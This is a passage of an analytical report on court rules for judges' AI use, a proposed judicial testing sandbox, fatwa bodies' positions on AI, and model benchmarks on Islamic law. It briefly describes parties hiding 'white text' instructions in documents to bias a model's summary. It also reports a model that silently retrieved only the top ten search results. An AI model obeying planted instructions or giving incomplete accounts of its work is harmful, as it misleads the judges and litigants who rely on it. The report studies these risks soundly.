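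A column in the National Law Review goes further and argues that rules can't make up for unfit tools. It says consumer chatbots produce plausible quotations and authorities, so a policy that tells judges to verify everything adds paperwork to courts that already have too much of it. This is a strong argument against relying on warnings alone, but it doesn't address the drift of interpretive authority to the model, and better tools may even make that drift worse. If a court tool's citations were perfect, judges would have good reason to relax, and they would then examine its choices among legitimate readings less closely than they now examine ChatGPT's. A tool's citations are easy to test, but the results don't show whether it has good judgment about meaning, which is harder to test.

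Court-built and court-specific tools also concentrate influence that would be split among several companies if judges each chose their own chatbot. When a state buys one product for all its judges, the vendor's settings (which sources to search, how many readings to show, whether to recommend a result) apply in every courtroom, and few litigants will ever see them.

Ho and Martin consider judges' current options unsatisfactory and propose a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most capable models. This would move some influence from vendors to court administrators, who at least answer to judges. Courts could also use the sandbox to run the swapped-draft experiment on their own staff, before a tool becomes so routine that nobody remembers how they would have decided without it.

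## Rules courts have adopted for judges' own use of AI

Courts have so far managed judges' use of AI more through written rules than through experiments. Most of the rules combine some of these duties: a judge must decide the case herself, check whatever a model produces, keep confidential material away from AI tools, tell the parties when she uses them, and use only those the court has approved. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of invented citations and leaked documents, so the duties address those problems better than the gradual shift of authority from judges to models.

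### Deciding the case oneself

A non-delegation rule requires the office-holder, not a tool, to make the decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has one in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026, under which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that judges may not let AI determine outcomes or displace their own reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts, everyone keeps effective access to a human judge, and a model's output is never binding.

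A rule against delegating decisions to AI clearly forbids a judge to ask a chatbot who should win and copy out the answer. It does much less to restrict a judge who reads a model's analysis, thinks it over for ten minutes and agrees, because that judge still makes the decision, even if the analysis has shifted their view.

Quebec's courts tried to make the rule more concrete by listing tasks. Their joint guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, are dated 31 August 2026 and cover judges from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal. They advise against using generative AI for legal reasoning, weighing evidence, deciding the outcome or writing any part of the analysis. A judge may consider using it for a few secondary tasks, such as correcting or translating her own text, ordering facts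 she has already identified by date, or finding a passage in a given document. She may also have it write a purely descriptive summary of who said what and in what order, but only she may decide what is relevant or credible.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who works on making law easier to use, accepts the principle behind Quebec's guidelines but criticizes the document itself. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he calls it a list of prohibitions and risks. He thinks its line between describing and judging is unworkable and rules out a task models do well, pointing out inconsistencies.

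Shniger overstates this slightly, since the guidelines do list permitted uses, but their confidentiality clauses rule out most of them. Under the guidelines, judges should not give a model draft judgments, notes on a current case or legally protected information. According to the attached checklist, very little of a judge's deliberation falls outside these categories. A judge who followed the guidelines could have a model polish a speech, but could use it for hardly any of her casework. Shniger is also right about summaries, because summarizing a day of testimony in half a page means leaving most of it out, and choosing what to leave out is a judgment about relevance.

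England is cautious about using AI for legal analysis for different reasons. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis, on the grounds that it is a poor way to find information a judge can't verify and that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Ireland's guidelines for judges also urge caution about legal analysis.

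The English rule depends on models being bad at law, so it gets harder to defend as they improve. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in roughly 75% of comparisons. In June 2026, Scottish Legal News reported a government plan to trial AI assistants that would help Crown Court judges with tasks including legal research. Quebec's rule depends on the claim that judging belongs to humans, so better models don't undermine it, although courts give up more by keeping it.

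### Checking the output

Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges in England and Wales must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, and remain fully accountable for it. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 recommends much the same, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). In Quebec, judges should go back to their own notes, the recording or the original document.

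Checking works well when there is something to check against. In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitral award, a private arbitrator's ruling, because the arbitrator had relied on books and cases that don't exist. Anyone who had looked them up would have discovered this. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that these references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and that the court's guidance on using AI extends to judicial decisions.

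Occasional checks aren't enough, however. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation in which leading AI legal research products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Even at 17%, a judge who asks ten questions has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of getting at least one hallucination, if errors are independent. The products have presumably improved since. But a judge who has to check everything may save little time, as Quebec's guidelines acknowledge.

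A model's omissions are harder to find than its inventions. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 examine whether a federal body had properly answered public objections when it withdrew its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model found a file of 88,800 comments, worked through more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with precise citations. Ho and Martin checked its individual steps and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge could verify every citation in the memo and still not know whether it had missed an objection.

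Nor does checking help when the model has picked one of two defensible readings of a statute.

The English guidance also warns that a party can hide instructions in a document as "white text", which a model can read but a person can't see against the white page. A summary of the document might then favour that party without containing a false statement. Under Quebec's guidelines, judges should examine the content, source and format of a party's document before they upload it. Shniger objects that the guidelines don't explain how.

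### Keeping confidential material out

Under court guidance, English judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. Confidentiality rules like this protect litigants' private information and the secrecy of judges' deliberations. These rules matter more now that AI companies are frequent litigants. Ho and Martin point out that a company with access to a judge's prompts could revise its strategy in a case before her.

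These confidentiality rules have almost no effect on who interprets the law, because a judge can ask an AI for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" without revealing anything secret. The rules can also make it harder to detect whether judges are gradually leaving interpretation to AI. From December 2025 to March 2026, Quebec's Superior Court tested AI assistants with 22 volunteer judges, and neither the court's leadership nor the justice ministry could read the judges' conversations with them. This was good for judicial independence, but it meant that nobody could later check the prompts to see how much the judges had relied on the answers.

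The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that no judge said AI had influenced a decision. Three of the 22 judges didn't answer the final survey, and the rules barred the AI assistants from interpreting law or drafting judgments, so there was less opportunity for influence. More importantly, judges may not notice when something has anchored their thinking.

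### Telling the parties

The losing party has the strongest motive to look for a mistake in a model's answer, but she can only do so if she knows the judge used a model. Disclosure is the duty courts have been most reluctant to impose. In England and Wales, judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The American interim guidance leaves judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* warns in its headline that readers won't know whether the clerk is looking at their case.

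Resolution 615 of 2025, issued by the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that they used generative AI in drafting it. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, so auditors can find out about it even when the parties can't. The High Court of Kerala, in India, similarly requires the district courts below it to keep a detailed audit of every use of AI.

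In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court required judges who use AI to show clearly where and how much they used it, and which parts of the ruling came from it. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and had put the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had turned to ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his own decision.

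In that judgment, it mattered a lot whether the judge had reached a decision before consulting the model. This is a sensible concern, because a model can't anchor a decision that has already been made. But a reviewing court usually has only the judge's word for which came first.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a case about a Texas law on collecting people's ballots. Judge Edith Jones added a footnote about the trial judge, who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI as an adjunct to his work on a Texas election case. She wrote that it was uncertain whether that was the case on appeal. She quoted Senator Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource theirs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using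 AI* (2026) reprints the footnote.

eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) points out that the footnote is attached to a sentence about "shoddy hypothetical analysis". The trial judge was Xavier Rodriguez, who writes about AI and the courts and later co-wrote an unofficial guide to AI for judges. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) argues that the very interview Jones cited shows Rodriguez using AI responsibly.

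The footnote sets no rule and finds no misconduct, but it probably discourages disclosure. Rodriguez drew a public rebuke by describing how he used AI, and a judge who used it the same way without disclosing it would have avoided one.

A disclosure rule also depends on judges knowing when they have used AI. The Canadian Judicial Council's *AI Guidelines* (2024) note that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, and AI summaries have since become a routine part of web search.

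### Approving the tools

Since October 2026, judges in England and Wales may use only approved AI tools for judicial work. The tools must keep data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and run with web access turned off. A steering group under the lead judge for AI assesses the legal, ethical and security risks before any new product or use can go ahead. New York's courts have had a similar policy since October 2025. It covers judges and staff on any device they use for court work, including their own. Getman, a legal blogger, notes that it also requires AI training.

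Approval is the only duty that lets a court test a tool before anybody relies on it. But an approved tool may later change. Halfway through the Quebec pilot, Microsoft updated the platform that the court's nine assistants ran on. Their behaviour changed, and the team had to retest everything before continuing. The pilot's checks also found a hallucination in the assistant that verified citations.

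Tests of this kind work best for questions with known answers. The Quebec team scored the assistants on 90 questions it had written, and the legal research assistants averaged between 7.8 and 9.0 out of 10. These scores don't show which interpretation an assistant tends to give when the law is unclear.

Quebec's guidelines, published five months after the pilot report, justify much of their strictness by the lack of any approved, secure tool in the courts. That is slightly odd, because 89% of the judges who answered the pilot's final survey wanted to keep using the assistants, and the report recommended making the most popular ones permanent. If the courts do so, the main practical reason for the strict confidentiality clauses will disappear, and Shniger's complaint will be much weaker.

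The EU's AI Act adds a legal form of approval for high-risk systems, which include those intended to help a judicial authority interpret the law. According to CEPEJ, the main obligations for such systems start to apply in December 2027, after amendments postponed them from mid-2026. A court will then have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and the Act's article on human oversight explicitly mentions automation bias.

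The word "intended" greatly limits the category. A drafting tool sold to courts clearly falls into it, but a general chatbot that a judge opens on her own initiative probably doesn't, because its maker didn't intend it for courts. The Act therefore seems to regulate the tools that courts already supervise most closely.

### How the rules compare

| System | Who decides | Checking | Confidentiality | Disclosure to parties | Tools |
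|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | AI may not determine outcomes or displace reasoning | Judge verifies every output | Nothing private in public chatbots | No general duty | Approved tools only |
| Quebec | No AI for reasoning, evidence or analysis | Judge checks everything at the source | No draft judgments, case notes or protected information | No general duty, but parties should get to debate outside information | No approved tool yet |
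| US federal courts | Caution against delegating core functions | Independent verification recommended | Recommendations on data security | Judge considers it | Courts encouraged to define tasks for approved tools |
| Colombia | AI may not replace the judge's reasoning | Judge verifies information | Judge protects personal data | Required | Left to later guidance |
| Brazil | AI may not decide autonomously | Judge reviews and stays responsible | No confidential data in private tools unless anonymised | Optional, with an automatic internal record | Preferably the courts' own |
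| Kerala, district courts | No AI for findings, relief or judgments | Staff and judges check results | Restrictions on cloud services | None, but courts keep an audit | Approved tools only |

These rules differ in force as well as content. Quebec's are recommendations, and neither they nor England's 2025 guidance sets a penalty. The American interim guidance isn't public, as Ho and Martin note, so a litigant who suspects a judge of ignoring it can't read it to check.

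Other American rulemaking doesn't fill this gap. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were moving towards shelving a prominent AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The dispute seems to be about what lawyers bring to court. Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in 2025, likewise covers machine-generated opinions that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. It would not apply to a judge who consults a chatbot.

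### A judge asks a chatbot what a word means

Quebec's guidelines would advise a judge against asking a chatbot about "landscaping", as Newsom did in *Snell*, because interpreting a legal text is legal reasoning. A more specific clause advises judges not to use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence the ruling unless the parties have had a chance to argue about it.

In England and Wales, the 2025 guidance discourages a judge from asking AI what a word means as part of research or analysis. But it accepts AI as a reminder of things the judge would recognise as correct, and she could say that the definition of an everyday word fits that description. The position statement would limit her to an approved tool, but she could still ask that tool to define the word. The American guidance recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions and otherwise leaves the decision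 to her.

Verification doesn't help much here. She can compare the answer with a dictionary, but if the dictionary settled the question she wouldn't have asked.

Newsom disclosed more than the English or American rules require by printing his prompts and the chatbots' answers in his opinion, but by then the lawyers could no longer respond. The Quebec clause seems to be the best rule available for this case because it would have shown the lawyers the answers while they could still respond. They could have tried other wordings, or pointed out that both chatbots' definitions shared a phrase with Wikipedia.

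Judges routinely look words up in dictionaries without consulting anyone, but when a judge asks a chatbot what a word means, the parties need to see the answer the judge received, because a chatbot's answers vary in a way that dictionary entries don't.

### A clerk drafts with a model

Many of the rules were written for judges, although clerks do much of the drafting. Quebec's guidelines cover use by judges ("par les juges") and don't mention clerks, though judges remain responsible for everything in their decisions. In a spring 2026 survey, Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks can use generative AI.

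England's guidance applies to clerks and other support staff, and judges whose staff use AI should discuss it with them. The American interim guidance and Kerala's policy also cover staff. California is unusual in treating staff and judges differently. According to the Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), its model policy applies to staff for any use of generative AI, but to judges only for work outside their role of deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers judges when they decide cases. A clerk's prompt about a statute can therefore fall under the court's policy while the same prompt from a judge falls under the advisory standard.

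Verification is the most effective rule for clerks' drafts. After a clerk's AI-assisted draft led to the faulty order in *Jackson Federation*, Wingate told Senator Grassley that a second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and that his chambers attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version. The printing rule alone would have exposed the nonexistent *Cousins*, because the chambers would have had no case to print.

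Neither measure would reveal that a model had chosen the reading. The closest thing to a rule against letting a model do so is in the optional checklist that the Cour supérieure du Québec attached to the guidelines. Judges can use it to check whether they did their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as a starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking.

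Those questions address anchoring, and the judge could later compare the record with the final ruling. But the checklist is not binding, and it is designed for judges who use the tool themselves. For it to work with a clerk's draft, the judge would have to write down her own provisional reading before opening the draft. Judges with thousands of cases will not do this for routine orders, though they might for the few that depend on a disputed word.

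### Every judge uses the same approved tool

None of the five duties covers this case, and approving AI tools helps create it. The judiciary in England and Wales put Microsoft's Copilot Chat on all judicial devices in April 2025. That July, it bought 300 licences for the more powerful Copilot 365 for judges in leadership posts, the justice minister told Parliament (Sackman 2025, *Courts*). In the United States, *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (LawNext 2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use Learned Hand's product. Los Angeles County's court, the country's largest trial court, is exploring its use for work from filing to drafting.

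Even if every judge in such a system decided for herself, checked every citation and disclosed no confidential information, the court's rulings could still converge on the readings the tool tends to produce. Disclosing AI use would help only if somebody collected the disclosures from many cases and compared them. Brazil's automatic records and Kerala's audits come closest to making that possible, because a researcher with access to them could compare rulings made with and without AI.

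The EU's fundamental rights assessment might cover a model's tendency to favour certain outcomes or readings, if a court interpreted its duty broadly. A tendency to recommend prosecution, like the one in the study of 140,000 ChatGPT memos, would plainly affect defendants' rights, but a court could much more easily overlook a tendency to favour one of two reasonable readings of a tenancy law.

Some courts would regard convergence as a success. CEPEJ describes the Bulgarian drafting tool as having functions that detect divergent practices, which are meant to make justice more consistent. CEPEJ also presents models trained on national legal texts as a way to avoid depending on foreign companies. If each country's judges shared one national model, their readings might differ more between countries and less within them. The courts would still need a way to notice which open questions their use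 of the model had settled.

### A testing environment run by the judiciary

Ho and Martin's proposed sandbox is the most developed plan for giving courts that ability. The judiciary would run the interface, logins and evaluation records, and would buy access to leading models from several companies. Judges and clerks could put the same research question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the results with ordinary research or known outcomes. The system would record which model and version produced each answer. At first, users might be limited to public records.

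The contracts would bar companies from training on judges' prompts, storing them or building profiles of users, and would restrict which employees could see them. Companies would also have to announce important changes to a model, like the one that surprised the Quebec team. Ho and Martin want to make it as hard as possible for vendors to treat judges differently from other customers. They cite Uber, which once showed police regulators a fake version of its app filled with cars that never arrived.

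Ho and Martin think the alternatives are worse. A ban would leave judges less able to scrutinise the AI work that lawyers bring them, and clerks could still use AI on their phones. Personal accounts are subject to consumer terms that a company can change. Established legal products have the best libraries but have lagged in Ho and Martin's tests. When asked to list every federal crime, Westlaw's survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that do not exist. South Korea's Supreme Court is building its own model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin think American courts lack the technical capacity to do the same.

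A sandbox would be cheaper. Stanford University runs one for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts opened a secure AI environment for judges and court staff in January 2025, according to its *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). Its built-in tool is based only on ChatGPT, so users have to leave the secure environment to compare that tool with commercial rivals.

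The ability to compare models is the feature that matters most for interpretation. If four models give one reading of a clause and a fifth gives another, the judge learns that the meaning may be unsettled, which she might not have learned from a single approved tool. Agreement among all five would be weaker evidence that the meaning is settled, since they could share the same mistake.

The main risk is that judges would start using the sandbox for live cases. Limiting it to public records wouldn't prevent this, because most briefs and statutes are public. A judge who had seen a model do well on last year's appeals would be tempted to try it on pending ones, and the court would then be using a tool it had not decided to adopt.

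The evaluation records also raise a secrecy problem. To find out how models influence judges, somebody has to read the judges' prompts, but prompts about a pending case reveal how a judge is thinking. Quebec's pilot protected the judges by letting nobody else read their conversations. Limiting the tests to closed cases would avoid most of the problem, because the judges would have no pending deliberations to reveal.

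## Islamic legal opinions: who may issue one, and what fatwa bodies allow

People who write rules about judges and AI can assume that everyone knows who the judge is, but a Muslim with a question about prayer or divorce often has to decide whom to ask. Some states, such as Egypt, appoint muftis, but no single hierarchy licenses all of them. A mufti's standing depends heavily on learning, character and the trust of questioners. A chatbot that quotes a verse and gives a confident ruling can therefore seem like another authority to consult.

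### What a mufti needs

*Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, a ruling by Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, sets out who may issue a fatwa, or Islamic legal opinion. A mufti must be a Muslim who is answerable for his own acts under religious law, honest, of good conduct, of sound mind and able to derive rulings. Citing the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah, Dar Al-Ifta adds that nobody can rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if he is a mujtahid, a scholar learned enough to reason from the sources to a ruling himself.

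Knowledge in this tradition also needs a known line of transmission. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, the content and the isnad, which is the chain of people who passed it on until someone wrote it down. Scholars grade each hadith from authentic to fabricated, and a broken chain counts against it even if the content is plausible. Teachers traditionally applied the same idea to books. When they gave a student a licence to teach a text, the licence named the teachers who had handed it down.

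A language model has no chain of teachers behind it. It blends what it learned from a huge number of texts and usually can't trace an answer to any of them. The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), an essay on Islamic thought, warns that pattern matching could replace chains of interpretation. A system that searches Islamic books and quotes them partly solves this problem, because a reader can check the book, but no teacher has vouched for how the system interprets it.

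Sunni Muslims, the majority, have four main schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its own method for deriving rulings from the Quran and hadith, and Sunni scholars recognise all four as equally valid even where the schools disagree. Shia Muslims have their own schools. Which school people follow depends largely on where they live.

A fatwa also depends on the person asking. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026), an article on the website of Jordan's Ifta Department, lists an understanding of present-day reality and custom among the conditions for a mufti. According to short answers the department prints beside the article, a person who fasts for Ramadan at home and then travels to a country where Eid, the festival that ends the fast, has already begun must celebrate with the people there. If they have fasted 29 days, they owe nothing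 more. If they have fasted only 28, they must make up a day, because an Islamic month can't be that short. But someone who has fasted 30 days and arrives where people are still fasting must continue to fast. A mufti therefore needs to know where the traveller has been and for how long before telling them whether to fast the next day.

Family questions are harder because the questioner may not know which facts matter. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, points out that a question about marriage may arise from years of disagreement, money trouble or worry about children. Someone who asks for a ruling may actually need mediation.

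### Why a correct answer may still lack authority

Even if a mufti and a chatbot give the same correct answer, only the mufti's has authority in Schauer's terms, because that authority comes from the source. The questioner may act on the mufti's answer without being able to assess the reasoning. The chatbot's answer can only persuade through its reasons, which people who need to ask about religious law usually can't judge. ‘Ayyad also distinguishes being able to produce an answer from having the authority to issue a fatwa.

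*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) cites a hadith according to which a jurist who errs after a sincere effort still earns a reward. A qualified scholar's honest mistake therefore has a religious standing that a chatbot's correct guess lacks. The mufti also answers to God for the ruling, a responsibility a chatbot can't take on.

A user who asks a chatbot only where to look, then reads the ruling in the recognised law book it cites, is relying on the book and not the chatbot. This seems fine, and none of the rulings below clearly forbids it. But the book states a general rule, and she still has to decide whether it covers her own case, which is the step that most needs a mufti.

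### One question, two rulings

A woman whose father has died and been buried abroad might ask whether her mosque can hold the funeral prayer without the body. Atif and colleagues use the underlying legal question as a sample item in their test, with each school's view and reasons.

All sides accept that the Prophet once prayed for an absent man, the Negus, ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founders of the Hanafi and Maliki schools, held that this was a privilege of the Prophet, so the prayer is not prescribed for anyone else. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it is prescribed. They argued that authentic hadiths establish the practice, and that anyone who claims it was a privilege has to produce evidence.

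A chatbot could give her this (invented) answer:

> Yes. The Prophet prayed for the Negus, who died far away, so you may pray for your father in the same way.

It is correct in two schools, it cites a real event, and it gives no hint that half of the recognised schools disagree. This is ambiguity collapse in a very ordinary form. If her mosque is Maliki, she may find out only when the imam refuses. An answer that names the schools needs just a few more sentences:

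The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow a funeral prayer for someone who died far away, because the Prophet prayed for the Negus in that situation. The Hanafi and Maliki schools don't allow it, because they regard that prayer as a privilege of the Prophet alone. A mosque's imam can explain which view the mosque follows.

The longer answer is better for nearly everyone, since it explains what the dispute is about and whom to ask. But it isn't a fatwa. A mufti would probably ask which school the woman follows and whether anyone held a funeral prayer where her father died, and would then tell her what to do. Listing the schools' views also invites people to pick whichever is most convenient, a habit that many jurists have long disapproved of.

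### What the fatwa bodies have ruled

Dar Al-Ifta holds that AI is permissible in itself and that its status depends on what people use it for, but rules that relying on AI applications to get a fatwa is "impermissible in Islamic law". The title of the Arabic version, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, uses the word for requesting a fatwa rather than issuing one. The ruling is therefore mainly advice to the public, and it doesn't cover a mufti who uses a model for research.

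Most of Dar Al-Ifta's reasons concern the quality of AI answers. It finds that the answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, that they rest on no sound method, and that the applications can't weigh time, place and personal circumstances. It concludes that no *current* application has the flexibility of a qualified human. Like the English courts' advice against using AI for legal analysis, this reasoning gets weaker as models improve. But greater accuracy wouldn't give a model the listed qualifications of a mufti, who must be a Muslim accountable for his acts. Dar Al-Ifta doesn't make clear which kind of reason would decide the matter if a model became reliable.

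In January 2026, news outlets reported that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta had answered a related question, whether people may use tools such as ChatGPT to interpret Quranic verses. According to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), it said that relying "independently or entirely" on AI interpretations is forbidden because it exposes the Quran to conjecture and misrepresentation. It advised people to turn to recognised works of tafsir (Quranic commentary) and trusted scholars.

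Headlines such as Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* omit the qualification that the ban applies to relying on AI independently, although the article itself includes it. The qualification matters because a student who uses a model to find which commentaries discuss a verse, and then reads them, is not relying on the model independently. Ata, in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, likewise reports that the Grand Mufti warned against relying *solely* on AI. A senior fatwa official repeated the word "independently" in July, according to the headline of Shorouk News' *أمين عام الفتوى* (2026).

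The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, took up AI in general when it met in Doha in May 2025. International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes developing and using AI permissible by default, under six conditions:

- its purpose, use, funding and results are lawful
- it brings benefit and prevents harm
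- it doesn't insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols
- it protects information, rights and freedoms
- it doesn't threaten individuals, society or national security
- people use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation

The resolution doesn't mention fatwas or muftis, so citing it as either allowing or banning AI fatwas is a mistake. The last condition might still apply to them, because a mufti who let people think he had researched an answer himself, when a model had done it, would probably not be transparent. The Academy also recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality, which suggests that it considered some of the larger questions open.

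Al-Sharif's article is the most detailed of these texts but has the least formal weight, because it is not a ruling of Jordan's Ifta Department. The department's official site lists it under "Articles", with a researcher's name and the date 26 April 2026.

Al-Sharif says no machine may issue fatwas, however good it is. He forbids a mufti to delegate the task to a machine or to pass on a ruling without understanding its context and effects. This resembles the courts' non-delegation rules. But he lets a mufti use AI to collect scholars' opinions quickly, index the evidence for them, archive past fatwas and help define the point in dispute in recurring cases. The mufti must review all output critically and follow his institution's approved method. For major new questions, he should use AI only to understand the facts.

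He also wants muftis to tell the questioner that the fatwa is the product of human reasoning and that AI was only a tool. Few courts require as much of judges. But muftis could start adding such a statement to every fatwa by rote, and it would reassure people most when the mufti had relied heavily on AI.

One of the uses he permits, defining the point in dispute, largely amounts to framing the issue, which strongly influences the answer. Yet he describes the permitted uses as serving the mufti without influencing the essence of the fatwa. In the case of the absent funeral, a tool might define the dispute as whether the hadith about the Negus is authentic. A mufti who accepted that framing would answer yes and never reach the real disagreement, which is whether anyone may copy what the Prophet did. Limiting this use to recurring cases helps, since muftis already know what those disputes are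 about.

Egyptian officials likewise accept AI as an aid but reject relying on it. In a July 2026 television interview reported in Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026), an adviser to the Grand Mufti called tools like ChatGPT a research aid and not a final reference for fatwas. He compared asking a non-specialist about religion to consulting someone who isn't a doctor about your health. According to the headline of Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026), dated 1 December, the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said that AI tools are not an approved religious reference.

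‘Ayyad accepts more public use of AI than these short statements suggest. He thinks it can help people find authentic sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholarly opinions and work out how to put a question to a scholar. In his view, a teenager who asks a chatbot about religion isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, as long as they then take serious matters to a qualified person.

### Official plans and working systems

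Egypt's fatwa authorities want to use AI as well as restrict it. *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ayyad, 2025) describes a Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence, a Digital Fatwa Innovation Lab and a fellowship for young scholars. Ayyad hopes AI will speed up searches of legal literature and detect extremist material online. His article is dated 10 July 2025, but he writes as if the Cairo conference that launched these projects were over. An Emirati delegate's printed speech, *كلمة مؤتمر صناعة المفتي الرشيد في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (الظاهري, 2025), dates the conference to 12 and 13 August, so Ayyad's article is better evidence of what Egypt planned than of what it has built.

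At the conference, the head of the United Arab Emirates' Islamic affairs authority met the Grand Mufti to discuss using AI in fatwa services, though the talks involved no specific product. TechNave's *UAE and Egypt explore AI to modernise fatwa delivery* reports that officials wanted AI to assist with research and analysis under human oversight, not replace scholars.

Saudi Arabia's Manara Robot is the closest thing to an official AI mufti. According to Middle East AI News, religious authorities introduced it at Mecca's Grand Mosque during Ramadan. It answers religious questions in several languages from a database and can connect visitors by video to senior clerics for complex questions that the database doesn't cover.

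This division of work is sensible, because scholars handle new questions and the machine repeats stored answers. But whether it works depends largely on how the robot decides that a question isn't new. The travellers who have fasted 28 and 29 days may ask in identical words, and a system that gives both the same stored answer will mislead one of them. Treating two cases as alike is a large part of legal judgment, so even a robot that only repeats human answers does a little interpreting.

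Dar al-Ifta has run an app called FatwaPro since June 2022, mainly for Muslims in Western countries. It has handled 6,740 fatwas, 3,470 of them in 2024. Nothing in Middle East AI News' account suggests that a model writes the answers, so the app is evidence that people want fatwas by phone, not that fatwas are being automated. Any popular chatbot also handles far more traffic than FatwaPro, and most machine-written religious advice probably comes from such chatbots.

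### How well models know Islamic law

Atif and colleagues wrote 120 questions, mostly about worship, from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Each question has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. Six models had to answer according to a particular school. GPT-4o then graded the answers as fully correct, partly correct or wrong, and people checked a tenth of the grades. GPT-4o was also the strongest model in English and tied for first in Arabic, with these shares of fully correct answers:

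| School | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 28% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% |

An English-speaking Maliki would have received a fully correct answer about two-thirds as often as a Hanafi. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is available online.

The drop in accuracy in Arabic surprised the researchers, since their source was in Arabic, but it may be smaller than it looks. The share of completely wrong answers was nearly the same in both languages, at 17% in English and 19% in Arabic. Most of the difference came from answers that were fully correct in English but only partly correct in Arabic, and human graders agreed with each other less on the Arabic answers. An answer could also lose marks just for adding relevant information, as muftis often do.

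The researchers then tested whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. Jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. On a tenth of the questions, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, or it would go to jail. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the time, and nearly all of the few answers it gave were correct. In English it declined only 20% of the time. GPT-4o never declined in English and was wrong on nearly half of the questions. A stricter prompt reversed some of these results, and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar, declined 84% of the Arabic questions but 4% of the English ones. When a model declines far more often in one language than in another, its refusals probably don't track whether it knows the answer.

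Without such threats, models rarely decline to answer. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 items from 38 legal texts, covering the four Sunni schools and three Shia ones. GPT-5 did best: 68% of its answers were correct, and 21% contained invented or false material. No model declined more than 4% of the time.

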